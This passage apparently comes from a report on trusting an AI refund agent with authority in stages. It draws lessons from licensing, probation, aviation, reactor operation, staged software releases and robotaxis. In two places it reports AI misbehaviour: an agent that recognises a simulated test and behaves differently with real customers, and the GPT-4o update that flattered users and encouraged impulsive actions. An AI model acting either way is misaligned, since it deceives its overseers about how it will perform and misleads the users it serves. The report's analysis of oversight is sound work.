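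There is some evidence on the other side. Italy limits the power of the cars that new drivers may use in their first year, and Balia, Brau and Nieddu found in *Depowering Risk* that the effect on accidents persisted after the year ended. Drivers may have learned better habits under the restriction, or they may just have kept the low-powered cars they bought to comply with it.

On balance, the data favour reduced exposure as the explanation. Graduated licensing still has a real benefit, because it prevents late-night crashes even if drivers learn nothing from it. Likewise, the refund shop's $50 limit prevents every wrong payment above $50 even if the agent never improves. But low losses under that limit don't show that the agent is ready for a $500 limit.

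### Job probation as a cheap way out

Employers use probation mainly to see how a new employee works, because interviews reveal little about this. It also lets them dismiss someone unsuitable before doing so becomes slow and expensive, as it often does. In Germany, for example, an employer and a new employee can agree on a trial of up to six months, during which either may end the contract with two weeks' notice. After six months, all but the smallest firms need a legally recognised reason to dismiss an employee.

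Six months is long enough to see whether a refund clerk arrives on time, follows the rules and is polite to customers. It is less useful for judging serious but infrequent mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good clerk makes one such mistake every two years on average, a bad clerk makes one every two months, and the shop dismisses anyone who makes one during probation. If the mistakes occur at random, the shop will dismiss 95% of the bad clerks and 22% of the good ones. If 20 of every 100 new clerks are bad, it will dismiss 19 bad clerks and about 18 good ones. The shop will never learn that those 18 were good, because it does not see how the people it dismissed would have turned out.

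Probation misses other things altogether. A clerk who starts in February may finish probation before the Christmas rush. A dishonest clerk may not get a chance to steal during the trial, or may wait until it is over. And since people on probation know they can easily lose the job, they have a reason to be on their best behaviour, which may not last.

The fixed deadline suits an agent less well than it suits an employee. It exists largely because dismissal becomes harder afterwards, whereas the shop can restrict its agent at any time. An agent should also stay at its current stage by default, whereas a German employee keeps the job and gains protection if the employer does nothing before the deadline. The shop does create a deadline for itself if it plans to let its refund staff go, because nobody could then take the work back.

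### How medicine trusts a trainee with one task at a time

Doctors in training have to start doing some tasks before they are competent at all of them. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide separately for each "entrustable professional activity" whether a trainee has shown enough competence to be trusted with it. These activities are units of real work, such as admitting a patient or handing patients over to the next shift. A trainee may handle routine admissions alone and still need a senior doctor in the room for a difficult procedure.

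For each activity, the supervisor chooses among five levels of trust. The refund agent could have roughly equivalent ones.

| Level | Trainee doctor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes only | Reads complaints and past decisions |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Pays after an employee approves |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Pays alone; an employee is on call and checks soon afterwards |
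| 4 | Acts without supervision | Pays alone; the shop audits a sample |
| 5 | Supervises other trainees | Checks the work of other agents |

The fifth level, supervising others, fits agents less well than doctors. A good doctor usually has some idea of how a junior colleague might go wrong from having been a junior. Issuing refunds well doesn't show that an agent can spot another agent's mistakes, and if both run on the same model, it may well make the same ones. The shop should treat checking as a separate skill that needs its own record.

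Everything in this system depends on the supervisor's judgement, and a single judgement is not very reliable. Some supervisors are stricter than others, some cases are harder, and few people enjoy telling a trainee that he or she is not good enough. Researchers express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between trainees. If one rating has a reliability *r*, and the errors in different ratings are independent, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

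*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, for example, it takes 16 ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for important decisions. Sixteen ratings from one lenient supervisor would not be enough, because they would all share the same error.

The question supervisors are asked also affects how reliable their assessments are. In a 2014 study of trainee anaesthetists, Jennifer Weller and colleagues analysed 338 workplace assessments in which supervisors gave a conventional score and also recorded how closely they needed to supervise the trainee. The supervision-based scores were much more reliable than conventional scores had been in earlier research, and adjusting for the difficulty of the case made them more reliable still. They also identified some trainees who were performing below expectations. Anaesthetists are probably better at judging how much supervision a trainee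 needs than at awarding marks because they decide every day whether they can leave the operating theatre.

The shop could copy this by asking employees whether they would have let a refund go out without reviewing it, and by recording how difficult the claim was. But supervisors may agree with each other and still be wrong, so a hospital would also have to check whether the trainees it trusted went on to harm fewer patients. The shop would likewise have to track what happens to refunds after it promotes the agent.

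### What changes when the probationer is software

All three precedents rely, to different degrees, on people learning from practice. This is a fair assumption about drivers. *Comparison of older and younger novice driver crash rates* (2017), which covers just over a million new drivers in New Jersey, reports a steep fall in crashes over the first year among those who started young. The fall was much less steep among beginners aged 21 and over, so some of the younger drivers' improvement may be due to growing up. An agent with a fixed model and no memory neither learns from practice nor matures during its probation.

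An agent with a memory can learn from its work, but it can also learn the wrong thing. If employees approve a wrong refund, the agent may store it as a precedent and repeat it. Medical trainees can learn mistakes this way too, though they usually work under several supervisors and have read a textbook.

The best evidence for graduated licensing is for its restrictions, which reduce harm by keeping beginners out of dangerous situations, whether or not they learn anything. Restrictions should work at least as well for software as for teenagers, because a gateway like the one in AWS's design checks every payment, while a 16-year-old can ignore a night restriction when no police officer is around.

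Graduated licences, probation and apprenticeship also depend on the probationer remaining the same person. A driver's record is useful because the driver is much the same after getting a full licence as before. But a supplier can replace the model behind a refund agent overnight and keep the name, so the shop should attach the permissions to a particular version.

A thousand copies of an agent can collect in a day the experience that one copy would need almost three years to collect, which no employer can arrange with a clerk. But the copies also share the same flaws. A hospital that misjudges a trainee has one unsafe doctor on the ward, whereas if the shop misjudges its agent, every customer whose claim triggers the flaw gets the same bad decision, possibly on the same afternoon.

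Finally, probation works partly because people fear dismissal. Similarly, new drivers in Northern Ireland know they will lose their licence if they get six penalty points within two years of passing the test. A refund agent has no wages or career to lose, so the shop has little reason to expect the threat of demotion to make the agent more careful. Demotion still works, because it takes away the agent's ability to make large payments.

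The supplier, however, can fear losing a contract. As a deterrent, the shop could tie part of the supplier's fee to the agent's performance after promotion, measured on refunds that the shop's own staff have checked.

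## How do pilots and nuclear reactor operators earn and keep their authority?

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators also gain their permissions in steps, but unlike most drivers and employees, they have to keep earning them. An American driver can go five years without driving and still be allowed on the highway. An airline pilot who has made fewer than three landings in the past 90 days may not fly passengers again until they have made three more under the supervision of a check pilot, who assesses other pilots for the airline.

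### From first solo to airline captain

A student pilot first flies with an instructor, who decides when the student is ready to fly alone. According to the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a private pilot certificate for single-engine aircraft requires at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. One solo flight must cover 150 nautical miles, with landings at three places. Each further certificate or rating widens what the pilot may do in one respect. For example, an instrument rating allows flight in cloud, and a commercial certificate allows flying for pay.

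Both pilots of a US airliner also need an airline transport pilot certificate. On the standard route, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a minimum age of 23 and 1,500 hours of flying, including 500 cross-country, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. The minimum falls to 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates with an approved bachelor's degree in aviation, and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree. Pilots who take these shorter routes can qualify at 21, but they may serve only as first officers, not as captains.

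The airline then trains the new pilot on a particular type of aircraft, after which the pilot flies passengers under supervision. On jets, this "operating experience" lasts at least 25 hours, according to the airline rules in the eCFR. It must include at least four complete flights, with the new pilot at the controls for at least two. According to GovInfo, the FAA added the four-flight minimum in 1995. Without it, a pilot on a long-haul route could complete the 25 hours in two or three flights and make only one landing.

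Even after the check pilot approves a new first officer, the captain must make every takeoff and landing in poor visibility, on a slippery runway or in a crosswind above 15 knots until the first officer has 100 hours on that type of aircraft. The restriction doesn't apply if the captain is a check pilot. At least one of the two pilots must also have 75 hours on the type, so an airline can't normally pair two beginners. To become a captain, a first officer needs 1,000 hours of airline or similar experience and must then fly under supervision again in the new role, with an FAA inspector watching at least one of the flights.

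The refund shop could copy the bad-weather restriction by letting a newly promoted agent pay ordinary claims while employees continue to handle those that arrive during a payment outage or a wave of fraud.

### The 1,500-hour rule and the evidence for it

In February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in icing conditions on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The next year, Congress required first officers to hold the airline transport certificate, which captains already needed. Before the law, a typical first officer had about 300 hours of experience, according to *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The FAA set out the details in *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (Federal Register, 2013), along with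 a 1,000-hour requirement for captains and a new training course.

The crash gives little support to a 1,500-hour minimum, because both pilots would have met it easily. According to the accident investigators, the captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200. The new course better addresses what went wrong. It includes at least six hours in an advanced simulator, where pilots must practise stalls, recovery from a loss of control, and bad weather such as icing.

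Four studies of newly hired pilots at regional airlines examined whether total flight hours predict success in their airline's training, measured by how many pilots failed to finish and how many needed extra sessions.

| Study | New pilots | Result for total flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 2,200 at six airlines | Pilots with 501–1,000 hours did best |
| 2012 | 4,024 at seven more airlines | Pilots with 501–1,000 hours needed more extra training; those with 1,001–1,500 needed less |
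| 2015 | 6,734 at 19 airlines | Pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did better |
| 2018 | 9,776 at five airlines | Pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did better |

The first *Pilot Source Study* found that flight instructors and graduates of accredited college programmes did well. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) reported that pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra time under a check pilot, and less extra training in later years, than those with more.

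After the rule took effect in August 2013, pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours could get an airline job only if they came from the armed forces or an approved college programme. The low-hours pilots in the two later studies therefore also had the most structured training, which may explain their results. These studies don't show that experience makes pilots worse. The two earlier studies avoid this problem because they cover pilots hired before the rule, but they contradict each other about pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours.

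The findings also call for caution because pilots reported their own hours, sometimes as estimates, and because the body behind the 2018 study accredits college flight programmes, whose graduates did well in it. The four studies do support the more modest claim that total hours are a poor guide to who will struggle in airline training. A record of failed flight tests looks more useful. Pilots with fewer earlier failures were more likely to succeed in the 2018 data. The Colgan captain had failed several tests.

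The studies measured training results, not crashes, so they don't show whether the rule made flying safer. Crashes are too rare to show it either. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash in the four years between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule, so even a perfect record afterwards would not have been an improvement. The FAA wrote in 2010, before it drafted the rule, that "experience is not measured in flight time alone".

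### A licence for one control room

Operating a US nuclear reactor requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Candidates normally start in plant jobs that don't require one, then train on shift, where they may move the reactor's controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. Before applying, they must make at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor's power or reactivity (whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). They can do this at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it. The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* also requires a written examination and an operating test.

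A reactor operator's licence covers one facility and only the controls it names, according to the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. It expires after six years, or as soon as the operator leaves the company that runs the plant. An operator with 20 good years at one plant therefore needs a new licence to work at another.

Control rooms differ, and a habit that is safe in one may be wrong in another. Shops differ too, so an agent whose supplier claims a million correct refunds at other shops should still start under supervision at a new one, where it has never used the order database or applied the returns policy. Its record is still useful evidence, so the supervised period should perhaps be shorter than for an agent with no record.

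Operators also have to requalify continually, in cycles of up to two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 manipulations and faults that operators must handle, where they apply to the plant. They must handle twelve of these every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the others every two years, such as a break in the main steam line or control rods that won't move. A plant may instead design its own programme from a systematic analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it.

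### Authority that lapses without use

A pilot who doesn't fly often enough loses permissions, even if nobody has found fault with the pilot. Under the eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, a private pilot may carry passengers only after making three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in the same kind of aircraft. Carrying passengers at night requires three night landings. To fly in cloud, the pilot needs six instrument approaches in the previous six months. A pilot who goes more than another six months without meeting this requirement has to pass a proficiency check.

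A pilot who has made too few recent daytime landings may not carry passengers but may still fly alone to practise, and can usually regain the permission by making three more landings on a clear day. The rule for airline pilots, the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, is stricter. It also requires three takeoffs and landings, but a check pilot must supervise them. They must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach flown to the lowest limits the airline may use. The airline can do all this in a simulator.

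Reactor operators keep their active status by working at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under a licensed operator, including a complete plant tour and all shift handovers. A plant representative must then certify that they are fit to return.

These rules exist because people get rusty. An agent with a fixed model doesn't get rusty, but the evidence about it can still go out of date. Suppose the shop's agent earned permission to handle gift returns during one Christmas rush and saw hardly any for the next 11 months. By the following December, the shop may have a new courier and a new type of gift card, and fraudsters may have found new methods. It would make sense for an employee to approve the first 50 gift returns before the agent handles them alone again.

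The shop's employees do get rusty, so the shop could apply the reactor rule to them almost unchanged. If nobody has processed a refund by hand for a year, the shop can't count on its staff to take over when the agent stops working. A few shifts of manual refunds each quarter would keep them in practice.

### Hours, events and examinations

Both professions combine requirements of different kinds.

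| Requirement | Airline pilot | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time served | 1,500 hours in total; 25 supervised hours on a new jet | 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter |
| Specified events | Four complete flights under supervision; three takeoffs and landings every 90 days | Startups, shutdowns and listed faults |
| Examined performance | Knowledge and practical tests; a check pilot's approval | Written examinations; a yearly operating test |

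Time on the job is easy to count and exposes people to problems that no regulator thought to list. But it provides little evidence about rare events. If an emergency occurs at random, on average once every 10,000 flying hours, about 86% of pilots will reach 1,500 hours without encountering it. A minimum test mileage for self-driving cars has the same weakness. The quality of the hours also varies. Of the pilots in the 2018 study whose records showed whether they had worked as flight instructors, four-fifths had. An hour spent watching a student circle an airfield on a calm day can't teach much about flying in ice.

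Requiring specified events fills that gap, provided someone knows which events matter, but it doesn't guarantee quality. A private pilot's three landings count even if all three are terrible, because nobody has to grade them. In an examination, an examiner judges how well the candidate performs, but the examination is short, and candidates prepare for what they expect to be on it. A sensible scheme therefore needs all of these, and the shop must decide how much of each to require.

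### Why rare emergencies belong in a simulator

Simulators let pilots and reactor operators practise emergencies safely. An examiner can't break a reactor's cooling pipes to see how an operator reacts, and although pilots can practise some failures in the air, a mistake there can kill them. A simulator also lets an examiner give every candidate the same emergency and repeat it until the response is right.

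Airlines may use the most advanced simulators for nearly all flight training and checking, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. The exceptions are the supervised operating experience, the 100 hours in which new pilots consolidate their skills, the check on an ordinary airline flight, and the inspection of the aircraft itself. Ordinary flights involve delays, confusing radio calls and impatient colleagues, and a simulator session can't reproduce all of that. Pilots therefore train for rare events in simulators but still need real flights to gain experience with everyday conditions.

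For the refund agent, a simulator would be a copy of the refund system with invented customers and no real money. The reactor list consists largely of equipment failures, and the shop could likewise test failures of the payment service, along with the difficult customers a designer will naturally think of. For example, the service can send the money and then fail to confirm it. An agent that assumes the payment failed will pay the customer twice.

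Pilots know when they are in a simulator, but they can't fake skills they lack. An agent can't fake skills either, but if it recognises the simulator, it may treat real customers differently from simulated ones. The model that Williams and colleagues tested recognised conventional tests.

### A thousand routine refunds or twenty hard ones

Suppose the shop can judge its agent on either the next 1,000 refund claims or 20 hard cases that its fraud team has written. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that one claim in 500 is hard and that the agent gets 30% of hard cases wrong. The 1,000 claims will include about two hard ones, and the agent has a 55% chance of handling all the hard ones correctly. Its chance of getting all 20 written cases right is less than one in 1,000.

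So the 20 cases are much better at catching this agent, but an agent that is excellent on hard claims and gets 1% of easy ones wrong could pass all 20. It would make about ten mistakes in the 1,000 ordinary refunds. At 10,000 refunds a day, it would make about 100 mistakes and the first agent about six, although those six might well cost more.

Before raising the limit to $500, the shop should therefore require a good record on ordinary refunds and a pass on the hard cases. The fraud team should write more than 20 new cases for each promotion, because an agent that gets 10% of hard claims wrong still has a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20.

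Testing pilots on more cases is expensive because it takes hours of simulator time with an instructor. An agent could work through 2,000 cases overnight, but the shop would have trouble writing that many realistic ones and getting its staff to agree on the right answers.

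## How does software get released in steps and rolled back automatically?

Companies that run large online services put each new software version through stages comparable to those in which a pilot earns wider authority, but over hours or days instead of years. They often automate the decision to promote a version or roll it back. They release in stages because changes cause most of their problems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping services running, attributes a majority of the company's incidents to new code or new settings.

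### From shadow mode to full release

Suppose the refund shop has rewritten its agent's instructions. It first runs the new version in shadow mode, on copies of real complaints. Next, the shop's own employees use the new version when they return something they bought. Then, in a canary release, 1% of customers get the new version and everyone else stays with the old one. (The name comes from the caged canaries that miners carried because gas affected the birds first.) If the new version does no worse than the old one, the shop raises its share to 5%, 25% and 50%, pausing each time to look for problems, and finally gives it to everyone.

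Running both versions at once makes the comparison fair. If the shop replaced the old agent on a Monday and compared the week with the weekend before, it could not tell a worse agent from a busier period. Google calls such before-and-after comparisons risky for this reason. It also advises engineers to run one canary at a time and to choose measures that suit the canary's size. A small canary can reveal crashes and failed requests, but subtler problems, such as slightly slower answers, take more traffic to detect.

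Engineers often control these steps with feature flags, settings that turn part of a program on or off without installing a new version. The shop could install software that can pay $500 refunds with that feature off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of Google's handbook, point out that flags also let engineers switch off one faulty feature and keep the rest of a release.

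### Error budgets and automatic comparison

Google's engineers set a reliability target below 100%, and the failures that the target allows are the service's error budget. For example, a service that gets 100,000 requests an hour gets 72 million in 30 days. If its target is for 99.8% of them to succeed, its budget for those 30 days is 144,000 failures. If the current version fails on 0.1% of requests, it uses half the budget, which leaves 72,000 failures for releases that go wrong.

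A broken release that fails 20% of requests would use up the rest of the error budget in under four hours if everyone had it, but in about 15 days if it went only to a 1% canary. Teams can use the budget to decide how much risk to take with the next release, and a team that has used it up will often stop adding features until reliability recovers. But this arithmetic treats all failures alike, and Google notes that it does not cover harms such as a data leak.

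Someone still has to compare the canary with the old version, and the service's overall figures can hide the difference. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of the time, the service's error rate rises by only one percentage point. Google and Netflix built Kayenta to automate the comparison. When they released it, Google's Andrew Phillips told SiliconANGLE (2018) that large companies were asking how to release software more quickly without breaking things.

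Kayenta grew out of Netflix's internal canary system, according to Kaul and Phillips in *Introducing Kayenta*. It collects measures such as errors and response times from the old and new versions and tests each measure for a significant difference. Its standard method scores the release by the share of measures that pass, and a release that scores too low goes no further. Like AWS's weighted score for agents, this score could hide a serious failure, so Kayenta lets engineers mark some measures as critical. A release that fails any critical measure fails overall.

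There is little independent evidence on how much canaries help. Davidovich and Chamley (2019) report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. One author worked for Waze and the other for Google, which sells cloud services for this kind of release.

### What a 1% canary can detect

If the same service receives 100,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the canary, the canary handles 1,000 requests an hour. The old version fails 0.1% of requests, but the new one has a fault and fails 0.5%. The canary therefore produces five errors an hour on average, where a healthy version would produce one. In the table, the alarm threshold is high enough that a healthy version has less than a 0.5% chance of setting it off at any single check.

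| Hours | Expected errors, healthy version | Expected errors, faulty version | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 56% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 99% |

The fault will probably show within an hour or two and almost certainly within four. (Checking every hour gives chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm, which sequential tests are designed to correct for.)

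A full release would receive 3,000 requests in under two minutes, while the canary takes three hours. Customers would see about 12 extra failures by then in either case, so the canary's benefit comes mainly after the alarm, while engineers are reversing the release. If that takes an hour, the canary causes about four extra failures in that time, compared with 400 for a full release.

A fault that hits one request in a million is much harder to catch. At 1,000 requests an hour, it will appear in the canary once every 1,000 hours on average, or about every six weeks. A canary that runs for a day has a 98% chance of missing it. The canary would have to run for about four months before full release to have a 95% chance of catching it even once.

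A single occurrence may not be enough to reveal the fault either. A million requests already produce about 1,000 ordinary errors, and the fault adds one. Unless that error looks different from the others, as a payment to the wrong person would, detecting the fault from the error rate would take more than ten years of full traffic. So a canary is good at catching common faults quickly but nearly useless against rare ones, however serious.

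The refund shop also has far less traffic than the service. It handles 10,000 refunds a day, so a 1% canary would get 100 a day and need a month to reach the 3,000 that the service's canary handles in three hours. A web server usually detects a failed request at once, but the shop may not learn that it paid the wrong amount until a customer complains or an auditor checks.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

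Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, released software in stages in 2012 and still lost more than $460 million in one morning. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, Knight began copying new code to its eight order-routing servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the missed server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that detected when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

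When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the programme it was meant for had not yet begun, so the servers had no new orders to handle. The stages therefore gave Knight almost no evidence of how the code would behave. On the morning the programme began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

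Rollback then made things worse. While trying to find the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven correctly working servers, and incoming orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg there too. Going back to the old code was unsafe because the orders had changed. Knight also had no circuit breaker to cut the router off from the market automatically. One account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders.

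The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code, enforced its financial limits and responded to incidents. Knight also paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and fixed that problem without asking what else could send wrong orders.

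### CrowdStrike: a clean record that tested the wrong thing

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage its frequent "content" updates, which tell the software what suspicious behaviour to look for.

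On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed more than 8 million Windows systems and sent them into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21, so it approved the file.

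CrowdStrike lists the success of four earlier updates of the same type among its reasons for releasing the new one. However, the earlier updates had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it. Their success therefore provided no evidence about what would happen when it did, and more updates like them would not have either.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Five days later, just over 97% of its Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and it took until 29 July to reach about 99%.

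CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added a check that stops the software from reading data that isn't there. It also began testing every new content update and releasing updates to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each expansion, and gave customers more control over when updates arrive. The waiting periods would probably have contained this fault, because a crash soon after an update is easy to notice.

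### Cloudflare: careful with code, instant with settings

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had the same gap. It released new software to its employees first, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans, and could roll back a release automatically. But it sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds.

On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to identify bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handled customers' traffic, so the software failed and many websites showed error pages. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

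Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. A job generated a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the job ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff at first suspected an attack. The gradual database rollout did not limit the damage, because each new file went to the whole network at once.

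Cloudflare had another failure less than three weeks later, on 5 December. It was using its gradual system to roll out a larger memory allowance, which would protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers turned the tool off with a change that reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this emergency off switch had never been used on the type of rule involved, and using it exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

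Cloudflare had promised after November to stop single changes from causing such widespread harm, but had not finished the work. It committed to releasing settings through the same stages as software in *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage. It conceded that instant changes were useful in many cases but rarely necessary. They are sometimes necessary, though, because a security company that waits days to block a new attack leaves its customers exposed.

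Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company had completed the plan by May 2026. A new system called Snapstone releases settings gradually, monitors the results and reverses them automatically. If a new file is unreadable, the software should now keep using the last good one. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on emergency access, because Cloudflare's own security tools had slowed the repairs. Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages, which is plausible for faults as visible as these.

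### The GPT-4o update that users liked

All these companies would have recognised the failure immediately in a canary. OpenAI had a harder problem in April 2025, when it tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on a small group of users and got good results.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests looked good and that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

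The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would not have helped, since it would only have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI thinks the training may have contributed in a similar way, because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also thinks that several changes in the update, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together.

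OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollback could not undo advice that some of them had already received.

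OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier. The sycophancy tests address the harm OpenAI had just discovered, but giving more weight to expert testers is more useful against the next one, because people can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

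The refund shop could easily repeat this mistake. If it judges a new agent by customer satisfaction, an agent that approves every claim will score very well. The shop should also check whether the refunds were justified, even if that takes longer than collecting customer ratings.

### Rollback does not reverse a payment

The shop can use most of these methods for its agent. It should stage changes to the agent's instructions, tools and refund policy as carefully as changes to the model, since one altered sentence in the policy can affect every decision. It should also assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that each customer stays with one version. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may then go to the old version. If the new agent gives a customer a confusing answer and the old one receives the angry reply, the shop may blame the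 wrong agent.

Canaries compare a new version with an old one, but when the shop widens the agent's permissions to let it pay $500 refunds alone, no earlier version has done that. The natural comparison is with the employees who handle those claims now. The shop could send a random 5% of the claims to the agent and have auditors check decisions from both groups without knowing who made each one.

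Agents differ most from ordinary software in rollback, because restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the new one did. Suppose a new version of an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, and pays 2% of them twice. After three days, the shop notices and restores the old version within a minute. By then the agent has sent 60 customers an extra $2,400 in total. The shop can ask for the money back, but some customers will refuse. If the agent has deleted order records, the shop may be able to recover them from a backup, but if it has emailed one customer's address to another, the shop can't undo that.

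The shop can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each refund for a day, it can cancel the last 20 double payments when it finds the fault. Customers then wait a day longer for their money, so the shop may want to hold only large refunds, or only those from a version that is still on trial. It can also move deleted records to a folder for 30 days before erasing them.

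Restoring the agent itself can also be harder than restoring a web page. If the agent keeps a memory of past decisions, as in *The Digital Apprentice*, the old version may inherit the new one's mistakes unless the shop restores the memory too. The old version may also take over refunds the new one left half finished, and pay some of them again. Knight's experience suggests practising the rollback before the release, with the kinds of orders and unfinished tasks the old version would have to handle.

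A small share of traffic can also cause a large loss. If the limit is $500 per refund, a canary that handles 1% of refunds, or 100 a day, could pay out $50,000 a day. The shop should cap the canary's total in dollars as well as its share of customers when payments can't be recovered, and the system that sends the money should enforce that cap.

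## How did robotaxis go from safety drivers to driverless service?

Robotaxi companies start with a person in the car who can prevent a crash, because nobody can undo one afterward. A safety driver sits at the wheel and can take over, but can also fail, as in Uber's fatal test crash in 2018. A safety monitor sits elsewhere in the car and can stop it or call for help. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has either role.

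Alphabet's Waymo worked on self-driving cars for about eight years before it removed the safety driver from any of them, and for three more before it offered driverless rides to the public. Tesla carried its first passengers without a safety monitor seven months after its robotaxi service began, though it had been developing the software for years.

### Waymo, city by city

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company enters a new place. Staff first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and later with that seat empty.

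Waymo began running cars without a test driver on public roads near Phoenix in late 2017. In an application to run such cars, Waymo reported 5 million miles of driving on public roads. By early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, 5 to 10% of them driverless. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the general public.

Waymo did not reach a million driverless miles until January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. By then its cars were carrying passengers around the clock in San Francisco and Phoenix. Growth was much faster after that. *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (Waymo, 2025) reports more than 14 million rides in 2025, and Waymo (2026) counts over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

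Waymo also admits passengers in steps. At Miami's airport, employees rode before the public did. When Waymo opened in Denver on 1 September 2026, only selected users of the app could book, and Waymo added others on a rolling basis, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). Waymo opened in San Diego and Tampa at about the same time to people who had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Six weeks later, anyone there could download the app and get a ride.

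Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is giving rides in Santa Monica to employees and their friends and families, and will open a waiting list for the public next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

Employees are useful first passengers because they report problems and forgive a bad ride. But carrying employees before the public protects only the people inside the car. A cyclist in Santa Monica shares the road with a Zoox robotaxi without having volunteered to, whether or not its passenger works for the company.

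### How miles with a driver become evidence about miles without one

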